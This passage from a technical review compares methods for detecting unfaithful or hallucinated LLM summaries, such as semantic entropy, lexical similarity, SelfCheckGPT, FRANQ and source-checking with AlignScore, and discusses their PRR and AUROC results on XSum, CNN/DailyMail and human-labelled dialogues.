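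The best PRR for any method on the emails or XSum was 0.14, averaged over all the quality measures. These include fluency and relevance, which we might not expect an uncertainty score to detect. He and colleagues tested the agreement measures only on GPT-3.5 and the dropout-based scores only on BART, so the benchmark can't rank all fourteen methods on the same summaries.

### Human labels on 100 dialogues

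Human labels avoid the problem of choosing an automatic quality measure. In the 100 dialogue summaries, annotators had marked the words affected by seven types of error, and He and colleagues measured quality as the share of words free of each type. They tested four agreement measures against these labels, and also checked how well SummaC ranked the summaries. The PRR values were:

| Type of error | Number of groups | Eccentricity | Eigenvalue sum | Lexical similarity | SummaC |
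|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information not in the source | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.31 | −0.11 |
| Fact attached to the wrong person or thing | 0.04 | −0.46 | −0.22 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| Opinion presented as fact | −0.18 | −0.71 | −1.12 | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| Wrong inference | −0.33 | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Wrong tense or modal verb | −0.24 | 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.27 | −0.23 |
| Contradiction | 0.03 | −0.17 | −0.17 | −0.18 | −0.60 |
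| Subtle change of meaning | −0.05 | −0.30 | −0.35 | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| Average | −0.08 | −0.17 | −0.18 | 0.21 | −0.08 |

All four agreement measures were better than random at finding added information, but none was much use for finding contradictions. This would make sense if invented details appear in only some samples while misreadings appear in all of them. Few studies directly compare sampling with checking against the source on human-labelled summaries. In this one, lexical similarity between samples did better than SummaC, which checks a summary against its source.

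But the results are too noisy to settle either point. If only one of the 100 summaries had a particular error, the PRR would be 0.82 if that summary ranked 10th most uncertain and −0.19 if it ranked 60th. The formula printed in the paper also shouldn't give results noticeably below −1, so the value of −1.12 may have been calculated differently.

He and colleagues also set the temperature to 0 to limit variation. If they used this setting for the extra samples, those samples would have been nearly identical, and the agreement measures would have had few differences to detect.

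The automatic quality measures did no better against the human labels. He and colleagues tested 15 of them, including SummaC and ROUGE-L, and all had a negative average PRR. This weakens the evidence from the emails and XSum too, since those experiments relied on such measures.

### Testing the consistency hypothesis

Agreement measures rely on the assumption that a correct output is more similar to the other samples than an incorrect one is. In *The Consistency Hypothesis in Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models*, Xiao, Bhattacharjya and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption on question answering, database queries and summaries. Llama 3 8B and a Mistral model wrote 30 summaries of each of the first 1,000 documents from CNN/DailyMail and from XSum, five at each of six temperatures between 0.25 and 1.5.

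Their main similarity measure was the number of distinct words that two samples share, divided by the number of distinct words in either. The practical form of the hypothesis is

average similarity of correct samples to all others > average similarity of incorrect samples to all others

A second form compares all samples only with correct ones, and a third compares correct samples only with each other and incorrect samples only with each other. All three forms held on average for every dataset, but more weakly for summaries than for questions or database queries, perhaps because even correct summaries varied a lot.

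A summary counted as correct if its ROUGE-L score against the reference was at least 0.2. Suppose the reference is "The Selby Point ferry will be out of service for three weeks":

| Summary | ROUGE-L | Label | Faithful to the ferry news? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Selby Point ferry will be back in two days | 0.55 | Correct | No |
| Passengers will go round the estuary by bus | 0.10 | Incorrect | Yes |

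The experiment therefore shows that summaries resembling the reference also tend to resemble one another. It says little about whether the source supports them.

The design may also make the hypothesis look stronger than it is. At a temperature of 1.5, a model can produce odd text that resembles neither the reference nor the other samples. Xiao and colleagues found stronger support for the hypothesis on questions when they mixed temperatures. The averages also pool summaries of different documents. If all 30 summaries of an easy article are correct and similar, and all 30 of a hard article are incorrect and varied, the hypothesis holds even though similarity can't separate good from bad summaries of either article.

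Xiao and colleagues then used average similarity as a confidence score. It had an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.85 on two sets of questions, but they did not test it on summaries.

### Later results on XSum

Semantic entropy has done much worse on XSum than on short questions. *Multidimensional Uncertainty Quantification via Optimal Transport* (2025) gives its PRR for three models:

| Model | TriviaQA | XSum |
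|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.57 | −0.01 |
| Llama 8B | 0.54 | 0.03 |
| Falcon 7B | 0.59 | 0.15 |

Higher uncertainty can go with better ROUGE scores. In *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026), uncertainty within one model had a correlation of +0.16 with the ROUGE scores of XSum summaries, but a useful uncertainty score should have a negative correlation. Disagreement between different models had a weak negative correlation of −0.21. A second model might not repeat the first one's misreading, but ROUGE scores can't show whether this explains the difference.

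In *OpenHalDet*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2026) compared 16 detectors on four Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They drew five samples per prompt at a temperature of 1.0, and GPT-4o mini labelled each output. The table shows the AUROC range across the four models for some of the detectors. The question-answering figures are averages over up to eight datasets.

| Detector | Question answering | XSum |
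|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.59 to 0.66 | 0.52 to 0.56 |
| Normalised sampled entropy | 0.63 to 0.70 | 0.51 to 0.55 |
| Lexical similarity | 0.60 to 0.71 | 0.52 to 0.61 |
| SelfCheckGPT with an entailment model | 0.63 to 0.74 | 0.59 to 0.70 |
| Perplexity | 0.67 to 0.76 | 0.54 to 0.64 |
| The model's judgement of its own output | 0.68 to 0.77 | 0.59 to 0.64 |
| PRISM, trained on the model's internal states | 0.71 to 0.82 | 0.62 to 0.68 |

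On XSum, semantic entropy performed about as well as guessing for all four models. SelfCheckGPT was the best of the sampling methods, perhaps because it tests each summary against the samples, whereas semantic entropy gives every summary of an article the same score. Even so, no detector, including those trained on internal states, scored above 0.70 on XSum.

The labels may account for part of this weakness. GPT-4o mini was given the reference summary as well as the task, and XSum references often contain details that the article lacks. The model may therefore have marked some faithful summaries as wrong because they differed from the reference. The XSum summaries are also all one sentence long, so the results are weak evidence about longer summaries.

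### Combining token probabilities with agreement

Some methods combine two kinds of uncertainty score. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLMs through Minimum Bayes Risk* (2025) combines a model's confidence in one output, based on its token probabilities, with that output's similarity to other samples. With AlignScore as the similarity measure, the PRR on XSum ranged from 0.18 to 0.56 across three models and three versions of the method. These values are far better than semantic entropy's PRR in the table above, but they may be inflated if AlignScore also supplied the quality labels.

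Neither part of the combination checks the summary against the source. If a model confidently writes that engineers found the crack on Monday and repeats this in every sample, both parts will indicate low uncertainty, even if the source doesn't support it.

### Combining uncertainty with a source check

Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues (2025), in *Faithfulness-Aware Uncertainty Quantification for Fact-Checking the Output of Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, bring in the source. Their method, FRANQ, estimates whether a claim is true when a model answers a question using retrieved documents:

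P(true) = P(faithful) × P(true if faithful) + P(unfaithful) × P(true if unfaithful)

AlignScore estimates the probability that the documents support the claim. For long answers, FRANQ calculates the other two estimates from token probabilities. If the claim is faithful, FRANQ uses the claim's probability with the documents in the prompt. If the claim is unfaithful, FRANQ removes the documents and calculates the probability of the same words from the model's memory alone. For short answers, it uses semantic entropy and the eigenvalue sum instead. Labelled examples help put the scores on a common scale.

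Suppose the probability that the source supports "the bus is free" is 0.10, and the claim has a 0.90 chance of being true if it is faithful to the source and a 0.30 chance if it is not. The probability that the claim is true is then 0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.30 = 0.36. Checking whether the summary is faithful requires only the 0.10, which comes entirely from the source check. The uncertainty scores help estimate whether an unsupported addition happens to be true.

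The next table shows PRR values for detecting false claims. Each range covers four models, and the first row uses whichever ordinary uncertainty score did best for each model.

| Score | Long answers | Short answers |
|---|---|---|
| Best ordinary uncertainty score | 0.14 to 0.26 | 0.26 to 0.53 |
| AlignScore alone | 0.06 to 0.23 | 0.16 to 0.37 |
| FRANQ | 0.18 to 0.35 | 0.28 to 0.54 |

FRANQ beat the best ordinary score in seven of the eight comparisons, but by only about 0.01 to 0.02 on short answers. AlignScore was worse than the best uncertainty score in every case. That result doesn't carry over to faithfulness, because the labels here record whether a claim is true, and the retrieved passages can be wrong.

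Fadeeva and colleagues tested this by having GPT-4o insert plausible errors into half of the retrieved passages. For Llama 3B, AlignScore's PRR on short answers fell to −0.03, while semantic entropy reached 0.45 and FRANQ 0.48. Checking an answer against its source can't detect errors in the source itself. Uncertainty scores may help if the passage conflicts with what the model learned in training and its answers vary as a result. The model would probably have learned nothing that conflicts with a news item about an obscure ferry.

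*HALT-RAG* (2025) measures the detector's uncertainty instead. It combines entailment models that compare a text with its source, converts their output into a calibrated probability of hallucination, and can abstain when that probability doesn't clearly favor either verdict. This helps a person choose which summaries to check by hand, without generating more summaries.

### What sampling adds when the source is available

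Tests of uncertainty scores often get their labels by checking summaries against their sources. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) combines several signals to detect hallucinations. To label summaries of financial texts, it has GPT-4.1 judge each one twice, with the source and a list of the source's key facts in the prompt. A summary counts as hallucinated if either judgment finds a hallucination. Anyone who trusts these labels could run the same judge on new summaries, so an uncertainty score would need to cost less to run than the judge or find errors that the judge misses.

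Sampling rarely takes less computation than checking a summary against its source. The ferry summary makes five claims. Checking them against ten samples requires generating ten more summaries and making 50 comparisons, while checking them against the news item requires only five comparisons. A long source narrows the gap because a program may have to compare each claim with many sections. With 20 sections, the source check would need 100 comparisons but no extra summaries.

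Fadeeva and colleagues timed Llama 3B on short questions. An answer took 2.2 seconds on average, and AlignScore took another 0.5 seconds to check it. At the same speed, ten extra answers would take 22 seconds if generated one after another, though generating them together would be faster. Li and colleagues found that methods based on repeated generation consistently needed more computation than those that reuse a single output.

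Sampling could still be worth its cost if it caught enough errors that the source check missed. Suppose a source check flags 60% of unfaithful summaries and 10% of faithful ones. A weak sampling score flags 30% and 20%, which corresponds to an AUROC of 0.55. If their mistakes are independent and a program flags every summary that either method flags, the results are:

| | Source check alone | Either method |
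|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful summaries flagged | 60% | 72% |
| Faithful summaries flagged | 10% | 28% |
| Balanced accuracy | 75% | 72% |

The combination finds more errors, but it nearly triples the false alarms. A trained combination could avoid most of the extra false alarms by giving the sampling score less weight, but the score would still add little because it is so close to guessing. Sampling works less well on summaries than on biographies written from memory. Claim-level support might work better on summaries than semantic entropy does, but none of the studies above compares it with a strong source check on human-labelled summaries.

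Extra samples may be more useful as alternative summaries, like the four candidates per article that Ladhak and colleagues chose from. A program could check each one against the source and keep the best. This would require the same amount of sampling, but it could replace an unfaithful summary instead of only flagging it.

Token probabilities require the least extra computation, because the model has already calculated them while writing the summary. Someone with too many summaries to check with a strong judge could use perplexity to decide which to check first. On XSum, however, its AUROC of 0.54 to 0.64 means many unfaithful summaries would be near the end of the queue.
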